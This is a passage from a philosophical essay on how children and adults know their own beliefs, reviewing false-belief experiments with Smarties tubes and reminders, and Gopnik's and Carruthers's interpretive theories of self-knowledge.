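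Other work on hindsight bias makes this explanation less likely. Birch and Bernstein, in *What can children tell us about hindsight bias*, describe the bias as a general difficulty in setting aside what one knows, whether one is judging one's own earlier state or someone else's. This difficulty should lower scores on both questions, so it would not by itself make children do worse on the self question. And in *Hindsight bias and false-belief reasoning from preschool to old age*, people's hindsight bias was unrelated to their errors about false beliefs. However, false-belief reasoning in that study stayed fairly constant from preschool onwards, whereas answers to the crayon-box questions improve dramatically between three and five. The study probably measured a rather different ability, which limits how far its results apply to Sobel's children.

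Another of Sobel's explanations is based on attention and draws on Victoria Southgate's proposal that infants register other people's mental states before they have a clear sense of self. By three, a growing sense of self may make a child's own states more noticeable to her. As she comes to understand that beliefs are hidden causes of what people do, her attention may return to others, because she mostly needs beliefs to explain other people's behaviour. Since this account does not involve memory, an experimenter could test it against the hindsight account by helping four-year-olds remember their first answer. If attention is the cause, they should still do worse on the self question.

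Bogdan argues in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late* that children should always find other people's beliefs easier than their own. A child can see another person looking at the tube, which is evidence that the person's mind is directed at something, but she has no such visible evidence about her own mind. When she thinks back, she remembers Smarties, but she cannot tell from this that she had represented the tube as containing them. Sobel's four-year-olds did find other people's beliefs easier, but his young three-year-olds and the Turkish children found their own easier. Bogdan could reply that these children were only recalling what they had expected to see and did not understand that they had been wrong. If so, a correct answer to the self question is weaker evidence than most researchers assume.

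### Ignorance, pretence and perspective

Nichols and Stich think that children know their own minds better than other people's in several areas besides false belief. Theory-theorists about the self would have to explain these gaps. Nichols and Stich's theory is compatible with the gaps but does not predict them, because it implies that children can detect their own mental states early but leaves open when they can detect other people's.

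Their best-matched comparison concerns ignorance. In 1988, Heinz Wimmer, Jürgen Hogrefe and Josef Perner let some children look into a box and kept others from looking, then asked each child "Do you know what is in the box or do you not know that?" Three-year-olds did well on this question, but significantly worse on an almost identical one about another child they had watched either look or not look. Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant replied in 1990 that young children do understand that looking leads to knowing, as long as the question is not double-barrelled. Three-year-olds may therefore know more about other people's ignorance than the original experiment suggested. But Wimmer and his colleagues used the double-barrelled wording in both versions, so it can explain the gap only if it confuses children more when the question is about someone else.

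The questions were worded the same way, but the child had different evidence for answering them. To judge another child's knowledge, a three-year-old has to notice whether that child looked in the box and understand why looking matters. To judge her own, she can ask herself what is in the box and see whether an answer comes to mind. She could do this without a special mechanism for detecting knowledge, but she can't check the other child's answers in the same way. The result is good evidence that children have privileged access to something, but it doesn't show how that access works.

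Toddlers' conversations offer similar evidence. Sobel reports that Paul Harris, Bei Yang and Yixin Cui (2017) found that two- and three-year-olds said "I don't know" more often than they told someone else "you don't know". The children also asked about other people's knowledge more often than their own. This suggests that children recognise their own ignorance early and treat others as possible sources of information. However, adults ask toddlers questions all day, so toddlers have many chances to say "I don't know" but few reasons to tell an adult that she doesn't know something. We therefore can't tell from these counts alone whether toddlers understand their own ignorance better than other people's or just have more occasion to mention it.

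The gap is widest for pretence, where the tasks also differ most. Craig Rosen and colleagues (1997) showed children a television programme in which the characters sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane. When asked whether the characters were thinking about being on an aeroplane or about sitting on a bench, 90% of three-year-olds chose the bench. Children of the same age had almost no trouble saying what they themselves had first pretended was in an empty glass. Nichols and Stich concede that the two tasks don't match exactly. The experimenter had told the children what to pretend was in the glass, so they could answer by remembering the instruction. Nobody had told them what the television characters were thinking, and they could see the bench. In a fairer comparison, children would hear an experimenter tell another child to pretend that the glass held orange juice, and then say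 what that other child had pretended.

Nichols and Stich's remaining case is a harder kind of perspective-taking. A child and an experimenter sit on opposite sides of a drawing of a turtle, which seems to be standing on its feet from one side and lying on its back from the other. In a 1974 study, between 33% and 50% of three-year-olds could say how the turtle looked to the experimenter. When Gopnik and Slaughter had children look at the turtle, swap seats with the experimenter and say how they had seen it before, 75% were right. But these children only had to remember a view they had already seen, while those in the 1974 study had to work out one they had never seen. A child could also remember a picture of a turtle on its feet without remembering anything about her own mind.

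Nichols and Stich mention a similar result with even younger children. When Gopnik and Meltzoff asked two-year-olds to hide an object from the experimenter, the children consistently put it on the experimenter's side of a screen or held it against themselves so that nobody could see it. Nichols and Stich expect that children of this age would do better at hiding an object from themselves, but they cite no study that tested this.

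## Why children misreport a belief they held a minute earlier

A three-year-old who says she thought there were pencils in the Smarties tube may not understand that people can have false beliefs. Or she may understand this but no longer remember what she thought, or remember it but be unable to ignore the pencils she has just seen. Psychologists have defended all three explanations, which differ most in what they predict will happen when an experimenter reminds the child of her first belief.

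| Explanation | Self question | Other question | Reminding her of her first belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of a false belief | hard | hard | should not help |
| Memory of the belief lost or too weak | hard | hard only for some further reason | should help with the self question |
| Present reality crowds out the belief | hard | hard | should help if it makes the belief vivid enough |

### A missing concept

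Josef Perner gave the most detailed version of the first explanation. As Saltmarsh describes it, infants up to about 18 months have a single model of the world, which they keep updating. During the second year they begin to hold several models at once, so a toddler can compare a room as it was yesterday with the room as it is now. But she cannot yet think about how a model relates to what it represents. That requires what Perner calls metarepresentation, the ability to represent a representation as a representation, which he thinks children acquire at about four.

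On this account, a three-year-old can think of a tube that holds Smarties or a tube that holds pencils, but not of a tube that holds pencils while someone believes it holds Smarties. This is true whether that person is Nicky or the child herself, so she should fail both questions.

Perner now explains the change at age four with a theory of mental files, which are stores of information about particular objects. In *Mental files theory of mind*, Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) say the theory also explains why older children still struggle to see that what people believe about an object depends on how they are acquainted with it. A man may believe that the woman he met at the gym is a dentist without believing that his new neighbour is one, because he doesn't know that they are the same person. If they are right, a child who passes the Smarties task still has much to learn about belief.

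One way to test whether children have the concept of false belief is to give them a strong reason to use it. In *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, Atance and O'Neill (2004) got three-year-olds to act on their mistake. A child saw a crayon box and said that it held crayons. The experimenter pointed out a sheet of paper on the floor and suggested that she fetch it to draw on. When she came back, she saw that the box contained candles. The experimenter closed it and asked what she had thought was inside. If she said "candles", the experimenter asked, "Why did you go get the paper then?" Candles give no reason to fetch drawing paper, so a child who understood false beliefs might notice the mismatch and correct herself. Each child also did a second version with a juice box full of sand and a cup to drink from.

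The 63 children, whose average age was three and a half, reported their earlier belief correctly half the time. They explained their action acceptably in only 19% of cases when they got the belief wrong, compared with 65% when they got it right. Atance and O'Neill scored the explanations generously, accepting "to color with crayons" and "because I was thirsty". Only 11 of the 123 answers mentioned a false belief. One child who had fetched the cup explained, "Because I wanted to put some sand in it."

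In a second experiment, with 28 children, they did no better at explaining their action when the experimenter asked for the explanation before asking about the belief. This suggests that they weren't failing because they felt awkward explaining an action after denying the belief behind it. In a third experiment, 69% of the children could explain why they had fetched the paper or the cup when the box held what they expected, so "why" questions were not simply too hard. Only 38% could explain it when the box had misled them.

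Three-year-olds are evidently bad at working out from their actions what they must have believed. A missing concept would explain this, but so would forgetting the belief and understanding too little about how beliefs lead to actions to infer it. Two findings count against the simplest version of the missing-concept view. Five of the explanations that mentioned a false belief came from children who had just answered the belief question wrongly, and it is hard to see how a child without the concept could say "'Cause I thought it was juice". Also, in about a third of the cases where children reported their earlier belief correctly, they still could not explain what they had done. Atance and O'Neill suggest that a child may be able to retrieve a false belief before she understands that it caused her action. This fits Nichols and Stich's distinction between detecting a mental state and reasoning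 about it.

### A memory that is lost or overruled

Nichols and Stich have to explain the children's error without giving up their claim that even young children detect their own beliefs accurately. They suggest that when the child first sees the tube, her monitoring mechanism produces the belief "I believe that there are Smarties in the tube", which later becomes the memory "I believed that there were Smarties in the tube". When the experimenter asks what she had thought was in the tube, her theory of mind also produces an answer. Because it is still immature, it tends to attribute beliefs that the child now takes to be true, and so it produces "I believed that there were pencils in the tube". She now has two conflicting beliefs about her past, and she usually reports the false one because the memory is weak.

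Nichols and Stich admit that this explanation would look ad hoc without independent evidence that the memory is weak. They find that evidence in an experiment by the psychologists Tamsin German and Alan Leslie. Each child hid a biscuit, which somebody moved while she was behind a screen, and then looked for it in the wrong place. Some of the children then watched a videotape of these events. When the tape reached the search, the experimenter asked, "Why are you looking there?" and then where the child had thought the biscuit was. Other children went through the same events, but the experimenter rewound the tape too far, pretending it was an accident, so that they saw a different child make the same mistake and answered the same questions about her. The children who watched themselves were much more likely to mention a false belief.

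Nichols and Stich argue that if a defective theory of mind were the only problem, children should have made as many errors about the child on the screen as about themselves. The replay helped only where there was a memory to revive. This is a good argument against the view that three-year-olds have no concept of a false belief, because a child can't describe her search using a concept she doesn't have. It is weaker evidence for a monitoring mechanism, because the tape could also have reminded the child of hiding the biscuit, picturing it in its old place, or being surprised when it wasn't there. A theory-theorist could say that she inferred her earlier belief from these memories, which she didn't have for the other child's search.

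The experiment is also hard to assess. Nichols and Stich give no figures and cite it as forthcoming, under the title "Self-other differences in false belief: Recall versus reconstruction". German's list of selected publications at the University of California, Santa Barbara, does not include a paper with that title. It does include a 2000 chapter by German and Leslie, which another paper co-written by German cites as evidence that memory aids help three-year-olds. A selected list can omit papers, but the study may well never have been published in full.

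Barreau and Morton proposed a different reason for the loss of the memory. While the child waits for the experimenter to open the tube, she keeps in mind her belief that it contains Smarties. She wants to find out what is in the tube, so once she sees pencils, the Smarties no longer matter. A young child can hold only a little information at once, so the new information overwrites her earlier belief before she has stored that belief in long-term memory. An older child has room for both, and marks one as what she thought and the other as what she saw.

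If so, an experimenter should be able to preserve the belief by getting the child to store it before the surprise. In Barreau and Morton's procedure, the experimenter tipped the contents of the tube into a bag without letting the child see them, showed her that the tube was empty, and put it away. Barreau and Morton expected her to store a record of the tube at this point, because that episode was over. The child said that the bag held Smarties, and the experimenter then opened it to reveal marbles. Of 30 children aged three to four and a half, 10 answered correctly about what they had thought was in the bag and what was really there, which is about the usual rate, but 18 answered correctly about the tube. In a second experiment with 24 children, 9 answered correctly about the bag and 15 about the tube.

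Eight of the 30 children reversed the answers about the bag, saying they had thought it held marbles and that it really held Smarties. Barreau and Morton doubt that these children were confused about reality, since the children had named the marbles moments before. The children must still have had their first belief in some form, because they said "Smarties", but they had not labelled it as something they only thought. Seven of the eight went on to answer correctly about the tube, compared with two of the 12 children who gave the same answer to both questions about the bag.

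The tube was also easier because the children had seen marbles in the bag but never in the tube, so the realistic answer about the tube would have come to mind less readily. The improvement may therefore reflect a weaker pull of reality as well as better memory. Barreau and Morton expect their method to help children only with their own beliefs, since it preserves a record of what the child herself thought, but they did not test it with a question about someone else's belief. Like Nichols and Stich and the theory-theorists, they also assume that three-year-olds cannot reconstruct a lost belief by reasoning. If the children were good at this, they could answer correctly without remembering the belief.

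Children should remember a belief better if they have made plans based on it. In their fourth experiment, Atance and O'Neill prompted planning by asking children questions, such as what they were going to draw and in which colour, before sending them to get the paper. Each of the 39 children did one task with planning and action, one with action alone, and one standard task. They recalled their false belief in 59% of the tasks with planning, 54% of those with action alone and 46% of the standard ones. Five children passed the task with planning but failed the standard one, and none did the reverse. This difference was statistically significant only because Atance and O'Neill had predicted its direction and tested for that direction alone.

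They interpret the improvement as support for theory-theory. On their reading, the child's plan is evidence that she did not expect candles, and enough evidence may lead her to admit a false belief. But planning should also have left a richer memory, which could explain the improvement too, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Planning did not make the children any better at explaining why they had fetched the paper. This is a problem for the theory-theory reading, because a child who used her plan as evidence about her belief should also have been able to use it to explain her action.

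Forgetting cannot fully explain the error, at least in the youngest children. It should make the question about their own earlier belief harder than the one about another person's belief, but the young three-year-olds in Sobel's analyses did better on the question about themselves.

### The pull of what is really there

Saltmarsh thinks young children know something about false beliefs but cannot use this knowledge because what is really in the box holds their attention too strongly. She calls this the reality masking hypothesis. It implies that children will report their earlier belief if something makes that belief as concrete as a real object.

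In 1991 the psychologists Peter Mitchell and H. Lacohée tested whether a picture could help children report an earlier belief. After saying that a Smarties tube held Smarties, some children chose a picture of Smarties and posted it in a toy postbox. They then saw that the tube held pencils. They were more likely to report their first belief than children who had posted an irrelevant picture.

Norman Freeman and Lacohée confirmed the result in 1995 and compared several kinds of reminder. Barreau and Morton report that 86% of the children correctly reported their earlier belief after posting a picture of Smarties, compared with 44% when they had real Smarties instead and 30% without help. In one experiment the children were allowed to eat the sweets, and some insisted with their mouths full that they had thought the tube held pencils.

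The children remembered posting the sweets as well as they remembered posting the picture, but the sweets helped them less. This suggests that they weren't just naming whatever they had posted, since the sweets should then have helped as much as the picture. Freeman and Lacohée's test question did encourage such answers, because it began "When you posted your picture in the postbox", and the picture helped only when the question mentioned the posting.

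The reality masking hypothesis also has trouble explaining why the sweets didn't help, since they are physical objects too. Barreau and Morton suggest that a picture can stand for the Smarties the child believes are in the tube, whereas the sweets in her hand are obviously different ones. If so, only the picture would keep her belief relevant to what she was doing, leading her to store the belief and the action together. Saltmarsh could reply that a physical object helps only if the child connects it with her belief.

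Researchers have had trouble repeating the posting result. *Video Reminders in a Representational Change Task* (Zelazo and Boseovski, 2001) reports that Mitchell himself twice failed to replicate it. In a 1996 study by Elizabeth Robinson and colleagues, children drew what they thought was in the container instead of posting a picture. They remembered what they had drawn but still denied having thought it was in the container.

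Saltmarsh filmed children doing the Smarties task and replayed the film to them. When she showed only the beginning, the children did better than usual, but the improvement was significant in only one of three experiments. They improved more when they saw the whole film and heard themselves say what was in the tube. After further experiments, she concluded that they were not merely repeating what they heard. In a later study (1999), Saltmarsh and Mitchell also found that replay helped.

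Zelazo and Boseovski found no benefit from showing children a video of their earlier answers. They first taught the children what a video camera does and then gave each child four misleading containers. Of the 38 children in the analysis, 21 watched themselves naming the expected contents, and the rest watched a woman say an unrelated word. To pass, a child had to be right about both her earlier belief and the real contents for at least three of the four containers. Four of the 21 who saw themselves passed (19%), as did three of the other 17 (18%). Some of the replays came ten minutes after the surprise, when the real contents should have been less distracting, but the delay made no difference.

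Fifteen of the 21 children could usually repeat what they had said on the film, so the children had not ignored it. In a second experiment, Zelazo and Boseovski asked 19 children, right after the replay, four questions about each of four containers.

| Question | Average correct out of 4 |
|---|---|
| What did you say was in the box on television? | 3.00 |
| What did you say was in the box before I opened it? | 1.42 |
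| What did you think was in the box before I opened it? | 1.37 |
| What's really in the box? | 2.95 |

The children could repeat the word they had just heard themselves say on film, but they did not use it to answer a question about the moment when they said it. None of the three explanations easily accounts for this. The film supplied the word they had supposedly forgotten, and it gave their first answer a physical form, as Saltmarsh's hypothesis requires. Children also don't need a concept of belief to report what they said.

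The reminder studies suggest that some reminders help some three-year-olds, but not reliably. Zelazo and Boseovski's measure is probably steadier than Saltmarsh and Mitchell's because it used four containers instead of one. German and Leslie's replay may have worked better because it showed the child hiding the biscuit and searching for it, rather than three seconds of her naming a box.

### Truth as the default

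Jerry Fodor and Alan Leslie offered more specific accounts of why children answer with the facts instead of the belief they are asked about. Fodor suggested in 1992 that young children do not use their theory of mind in these tasks, but a simpler strategy that is biased towards reality. Nichols and Stich are willing to accept this, since the same strategy would give the child a false answer about her own past belief and could override an accurate memory just as a faulty theory would.

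Leslie starts from the fact that beliefs are supposed to be true. When we work out what someone believes, the sensible first guess is therefore that their belief is true. To attribute a false belief, we have to suppress that guess and choose another answer, and three-year-olds are not yet good at suppressing it. The first guess is the same whoever the believer is, so on this account children should have trouble with both their own past false beliefs and other people's false beliefs.

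Leslie and a colleague tested the idea on four-year-olds who had already passed a standard false-belief task. In their story, a girl wants to put a piece of fish in one of two boxes, but not in the one with a sick kitten, because the fish would make the kitten sicker. The kitten then moves to the other box. When the girl saw it move, 15 of 16 children correctly predicted where she would put the fish. When she had not seen it move, only 6 of 16 did, although nearly all the children tested could say where she thought the kitten was. To predict correctly in that case, they had to ignore where the kitten really was and also avoid the box where the girl thought it was. The children who failed understood that she had a false belief, but the task was too demanding for them.

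Wimmer and Hartl's changed-contents experiment limits how much this kind of account can explain. Three-year-olds answered correctly, although the new contents were as real and recent as the pencils in the standard task. Saltmarsh can explain this, because the children had first seen real Smarties in the tube, which tied their belief to something physical. She also used a misleading box that held two different things in turn to test Wimmer and Hartl's suggestion that children hear "What did you think was inside?" as "What was inside?" Children who heard the question that way should have named the earlier contents, but most named the current ones.

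### What a wrong answer shows

Bloom and German (2000) argue in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that psychologists should stop treating failure on this task as a sign that a child lacks a theory of mind. They mainly discuss stories like Maxi's, but say their arguments apply equally when the child has to report her own false belief.

Their first reason is that three-year-olds fail similar tasks that have nothing to do with belief. If someone photographs a scene and then rearranges it, the children are poor at saying what the photograph shows. They also struggle to say where an object would be if some earlier event had not happened. In a task devised by Daniel Roth and Leslie, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box and a basket behind a screen. The child then sees another marble move from a second box to a second basket in front of the screen. When asked where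 the marble behind the screen is, three-year-olds tend to get it wrong, even though they only have to ignore the arrangement in front of them.

Bloom and German's second reason is that children show an understanding of minds well before they pass the false-belief task. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds wanted a parent's help to reach a toy on a high shelf. They named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there.

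The first argument shows that a wrong answer to the self question may have several causes. It doesn't show that three-year-olds have the concept of a false belief, and Bloom and German accept that children this age may lack it. The second argument is less relevant here, because a child could notice that her mother hasn't seen something without understanding that anyone, herself included, can be wrong. Bloom and German also concede that children pass easier versions of the task only about six months to a year earlier. Gopnik can therefore reply that children acquire the concept a little earlier than she thought, in a fragile form, and still maintain that they begin applying it to themselves and to others at the same time.

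### Past beliefs and present ones

All these experiments ask about a belief the child has given up, because a question about her current belief could not reveal this sort of mistake. If the experimenter asked her, while the tube was still closed, what she thinks is in it, she would say "Smarties". She would give the same answer if she had no way of detecting her beliefs and was just telling the experimenter about the tube, because what she believes now is always what she takes to be true. Saltmarsh opens her first chapter with a related remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no significant use in the first person present.

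The Smarties task asks children to recall a past belief, but theories of self-knowledge are chiefly about how we know what we think now. Two girls looking at the closed tube could both know that they think it holds Smarties, but in different ways. One has a mechanism that detects her belief directly, while the other hears herself say "Smarties!" in her head and infers what she believes. When the tube turns out to hold pencils, both have to recall a belief they no longer hold. If they remember poorly and their theory of mind leads them to assume that people believe what is true, both will say they thought it held pencils. A right answer wouldn't show which way a girl knew her belief either, since both could work out that anyone would have expected Smarties.

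In a brain-imaging study by Saxe and colleagues at MIT, participants formed true and false beliefs or watched another person do so, and later had to recall those beliefs. They were worse at recalling their own beliefs than the other person's, and thinking about their own beliefs activated brain regions that usually respond when people think about other minds. This suggests that we sometimes reconstruct our past beliefs much as we work out someone else's. But this study, too, leaves open how the participants knew what they believed at the time.

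Carruthers argues in *How we know our own minds* that evidence from child development does not help decide between the rival theories. He takes this position even though the children's mistakes might seem to support his own view, which is that we know our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the mindreading we use on other people.

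## How mindreading could produce self-knowledge

Theory-theorists about the self have to explain how an adult knows what she currently thinks, and why she never notices herself working it out. Alison Gopnik offered an explanation in 1993, and Peter Carruthers has since developed a much more detailed one. Both hold that we infer our own beliefs, but they differ over what we infer them from and why we don't notice ourselves doing it.

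### Gopnik's comparison with experts

In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik argued against the common view that we know our own minds directly from experience but infer what other people think. She based her case on the change in children's answers at about age four, and concluded that adults too know their own minds by applying a theory.

On this account, a woman who judges that she believes the shop is open infers this from evidence. She has put on her coat and picked up a shopping bag, she remembers that it is Tuesday, and she may also have some inner experience to go on. She has a theory of how such evidence relates to beliefs, which she would also use to work out what her brother believed if she saw him putting on his coat. The theory leads her to conclude "I think the shop is open", and she is aware only of this conclusion.

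Gopnik explains why we don't notice the reasoning behind our self-knowledge by comparing us with experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a chess player who seems simply to see that a move is strong and a doctor who immediately recognises cancer in a patient. Both rely on a great deal of learning, but neither notices any reasoning. We have been attributing mental states since childhood, so we are experts too, and Gopnik thinks our expertise creates the same illusion of direct perception.

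The comparison shows that a judgment can feel direct even though it depends on a theory. But our judgments about our own beliefs might feel direct because they are direct. The comparison also doesn't explain why our own thoughts are often plainer to us than other people's. We are experts on other people too, and sometimes we seem just to see that a friend is angry. But we hardly ever seem to see that she is thinking about her tax return, while our own thoughts about tax returns feel plain to us. Since we have had practice with both, Gopnik needs to add that we have better evidence in our own case.

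She does suggest, in a passage that Nichols and Stich quote, that we may be able to detect some of our own mental activity "in a vague and unspecified way", and she calls what we detect "the Cartesian buzz". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thought this evidence might explain how people can draw conclusions about their own minds when they are "perfectly still and silent". She also thought we override it very easily.

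That would explain why the buzz does not help a three-year-old with the Smarties tube. She may have had some inner sign of expecting Smarties, but her immature theory overrides it. Nichols and Stich give a similar explanation, except that in theirs the theory overrides a memory of the belief itself, while in Gopnik's the child has only a hint, which she needs the theory to interpret.

### What the theory has to work on

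Nichols and Stich complain that theory-theorists rarely say what evidence we use when we apply the theory of mind to ourselves. They consider three possibilities and find none satisfactory.

The version they call crazy gives a person only her outward behaviour, her surroundings and her memories as evidence of what she is thinking. It fails because she can report her thoughts even while sitting still.

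Suppose, then, that she has some further evidence that nobody else has. Nichols and Stich call this the "under-described version", because theory-theorists have not said what the evidence is. Nichols and Stich say they have no serious idea what such a Cartesian buzz could be, or how anyone could get from it to the conclusion that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. They also give the example of believing that the Brooklyn Bridge is about eight blocks south of the Manhattan Bridge. A vague buzz would presumably be the same if she thought the distance was nine blocks. They claim only that nobody can evaluate this version until its defenders say what the evidence is, not that they have refuted it.

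The most natural account of how mindreading produces self-knowledge lets the theory of mind draw directly on the person's own beliefs and desires, but this makes the theory unnecessary. If part of someone's mind already has access to the belief that the shop is open, it only needs to put "I believe that" in front of it. The person does not need to know how beliefs arise or what people do because of them.

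A theory-theorist could answer that a person does need to know what a belief is, and that she learns this from the theory. Nichols and Stich don't dispute this, and allow that a young child's inner label may not mean "I believe" until she can draw the inferences that a theory of mind makes possible. This would save the claim that we use the same concepts for ourselves and for others, but not the claim that we use the same mechanism, because we would be detecting the belief with something other than the theory.

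Theory-theorists can answer the argument by pointing to extra evidence that is definite enough to support a precise conclusion but not so complete that it makes the theory redundant. For example, the sentence "the shop will be shut by now" may run through a woman's head. Its content is precise, but the words alone do not settle whether she believes it, fears it, or is remembering what her brother said. She could use a theory of mind to work out which.

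### One faculty and its sensory evidence

Carruthers builds his account on evidence of this kind. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* summarises his interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory, which holds that a single mindreading faculty gives us all our knowledge of propositional attitudes, both our own and other people's. The faculty receives only sensory information, which it has to interpret whether the thoughts are our own or someone else's.

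"Interpret" has a specific meaning here. The philosopher Alex Byrne, reviewing *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, takes the clearest definition from Carruthers's 2009 paper. A process is interpretive if it uses information about a person's circumstances, her current or recent behaviour, or the rest of her current or recent mental life. We have to rely on such information to work out what other people think. If we could learn without such information that we had made a decision, our access to the decision would not be interpretive.

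Carruthers explains what reaches the mindreading faculty using the idea of global broadcasting, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed as part of a theory of consciousness. The brain processes far more sensory information than we are aware of. When we attend to some of it, such as a voice across the room, it is broadcast to many mental systems at once, including the mindreading faculty and the systems we use for remembering, reasoning and planning.

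Carruthers thinks the mindreading faculty obviously needs access to perception, since nobody could work out what another person means by a smile or a remark without seeing or hearing it. But a faculty that evolved for understanding other people would not need access to the systems that produce its owner's judgments and decisions, and Carruthers thinks it has none. In his 2009 paper, he argues that theories with a separate faculty of introspection have evolutionary commitments of their own, and that the evidence goes against their predictions.

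Mental images are broadcast in the same way as perceptions. A person who imagines her mother's face uses much of the machinery she would use to see it. Inner speech, on this view, is imagery of the sound of someone talking, so the faculty that evolved to interpret other people's speech also receives a person's own inner speech.

Carruthers therefore accepts that we have introspective access to what we see, hear and imagine. When the mindreading faculty receives a visual representation of a person smiling, it can produce the judgment "I am seeing a person smiling" without considering the circumstances. But judgments, decisions, beliefs and intentions are not themselves broadcast. As *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) describes the theory, we learn about them through swift, unconscious self-interpretation.

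This supplies what was missing from Gopnik's buzz. If someone asks a woman where she wants to spend Christmas, she may picture a street in Paris, feel pleased, and hear herself say "Paris" in her head. If the question is about the two bridges, she may picture a map or just find herself saying "about eight blocks". The mindreading faculty then treats her silent answer much as it would treat somebody else's.

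Byrne calls Carruthers the heir of Gilbert Ryle. Unlike Ryle, Carruthers can explain how we become aware of our inner speech, but to do so he must give up the claim that we know our own minds in exactly the same way we know other people's. We have introspective access to our own inner speech, and nobody else has any access to it.

### Deciding to fetch a book

A man in an armchair becomes aware that he has just decided to fetch an atlas from the shelf. He has not yet moved or spoken, and it seems to him that he simply knows what he has decided. Carruthers says in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we interpret ourselves using our circumstances, behaviour and sensory imagery, including inner speech. The man might have all of the following evidence.

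| Cue | What it suggests | Could an onlooker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| He has been reading about a river, and the atlas is across the room | He has a reason to want the atlas | Yes |
| He has stopped reading and is looking at the shelf | His attention has moved to the books | Yes |
| A minute ago he asked himself where the river rises | He wants to answer a particular question | No |
| He pictures the atlas and his hand reaching for it | The action he has in mind is fetching that book | No |
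| He feels a slight pull towards it | He is in favour of the action | No |
| He says "I'll get the atlas" in his head | He has made up his mind | No |

An onlooker who knew what he was reading might guess that he wanted the atlas. His private cues let him be more definite than the onlooker, but none of them is the decision itself. He could picture his hand reaching for the atlas because he remembers fetching it yesterday, and he could feel a pull towards it and still stay where he is. His mindreading faculty attributes a decision to him because that best explains the cues taken together.

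When he says "I'll get the atlas" to himself, a defender of the ISA theory can deny that this inner sentence is the decision. A decision is supposed to settle what one will do, and the sentence does that only if he takes it as expressing a decision and wants to carry out what he has decided. If he were rehearsing a line from a play, he would say the same words and stay in his chair. On this view the sentence is a conscious event that may help get him to his feet, but the decision itself is not conscious. Carruthers concludes more generally that there are hardly any kinds of conscious propositional attitude, and that there is no such thing as conscious agency.

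The theory also predicts that if the cues pointed to a decision the man had not made, he would sincerely report having made it. Carruthers's main evidence for the theory is that people do sometimes confabulate about their attitudes in this way.

Carruthers points out that the man's private cues need not make him more reliable about himself than an informed observer, because more data do not always lead to better conclusions. But Byrne notes that the ISA theory is compatible with the man being considerably more accurate than the observer.

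### Why the mind seems transparent to itself

Carruthers does not appeal to expertise to explain why we fail to notice all this interpretation. He thinks the mindreading faculty contains two rules, which it may have from birth or acquire by learning:

1. If someone thinks that she is in a mental state, then she is in it.
2. If someone thinks that she is not in a mental state, then she is not in it.

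The rules save effort when we deal with other people. If a colleague says she is annoyed, we may wonder whether she is sincere, but we seldom ask whether she is mistaken. Assuming she is right about herself gives us a quick answer that is usually good enough.

The rules leave no room for error when a person applies them to herself. She will at first be baffled if asked whether she could be wrong about what she believes, because the rule has her infer "I believe it" directly from "I think I believe it". She can learn that mistakes are possible, but only by reflecting on things like self-deception or experimental results. Carruthers thinks this explains why philosophers from Aristotle to Locke found the mind's knowledge of itself so secure.

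He also uses the rules to explain why our own speech never seems ambiguous to us. When someone else speaks, the mindreading and language faculties quickly produce a first interpretation from grammar, tone of voice and context. If that interpretation has weak support, if another fits nearly as well, or if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, we slow down to consider what the speaker meant, and then we notice that we are interpreting. With our own speech we go no further than the first interpretation, because the rules imply that we already have direct access to the thought behind it.

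This deals with the difficulty that Gopnik's comparison left open. We have had plenty of practice at understanding other people, but we sometimes notice that we are interpreting them because we know they may lie or hide their motives. We don't have the same reason to question our interpretations of ourselves.

Byrne doubts that the rules explain quite what Carruthers wants them to explain. They might lead people to believe that they cannot be wrong about their own minds. But someone could know her own mind by interpretation and be right every time it mattered, or have non-interpretive access and often be wrong. Only strict infallibility would rule out interpretation, and Byrne thinks ordinary people are unlikely to have reasoned that far. He suspects they have no opinion about whether their access to their thoughts is interpretive in Carruthers's technical sense.

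If Byrne is right, Carruthers has less to explain away than he supposes. He would face a widespread belief that we can't be wrong about ourselves, which most philosophers already reject, rather than a universal intuition against the ISA theory. Whether or not Byrne is right, the two rules are not evidence for the theory. Carruthers infers them from what a well-designed mindreading faculty would need, and a faculty with those rules could exist alongside a real power of introspection. But he can fairly claim that the feeling of direct access is weak evidence that the access is direct, because we would probably have the feeling either way.

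The theory could still be refuted. It would count strongly against the theory if people could reliably report particular judgments or decisions when they had no relevant imagery, inner speech, feelings, behaviour or circumstances to go on. It would also count against the theory if some people lost the ability to understand others but could still report their own attitudes normally.

Carruthers's opponents who know the evidence on confabulation usually say that we sometimes interpret ourselves and sometimes have direct access to our thoughts. He also asks them for a principled account of when we do each. If they had one that predicted people's mistakes better than the ISA theory does, he would have to concede. The demand is reasonable, but it applies to him too. He needs to say in advance which cues will mislead people, because afterwards he could nearly always find some cue that could have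 produced a given report.

### Thoughts without words or pictures

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from people who report having thoughts with no sensory features. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random moments during the day. When it sounds, they note what they were experiencing just before, and he later interviews them about it in detail. Many report inner speech or images, but some also report what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, in which they were thinking something definite without words, pictures or other symbols.

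Carruthers cannot easily dismiss these reports as mistakes about imagery. He holds that people have introspective access to their images and inner speech, so they should usually be right when they say they had none. He therefore has to explain how they knew what they were thinking.

In many cases people's circumstances would be enough for them to infer what they were thinking. Suppose the beeper goes off while a woman is holding a box of cereal in a supermarket, and she reports that she was wondering whether to buy it. Anyone watching her might have said the same. She could have interpreted her own behaviour quickly and unconsciously, and because she was not aware of doing so, it would seem to her that she had simply noticed the thought.

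Thoughts unrelated to what the person is doing are harder to explain. A man may be washing up when the beeper sounds, and report that he was wondering whether his sister still has her old van. Nothing about the washing up suggests this thought. Carruthers can still appeal to the man's recent mental life, since an image of the van might have passed through his mind a few seconds before the beep. Hurlburt asks only about the last moment before the beep, so the man might not mention the image, or he might already have forgotten it.

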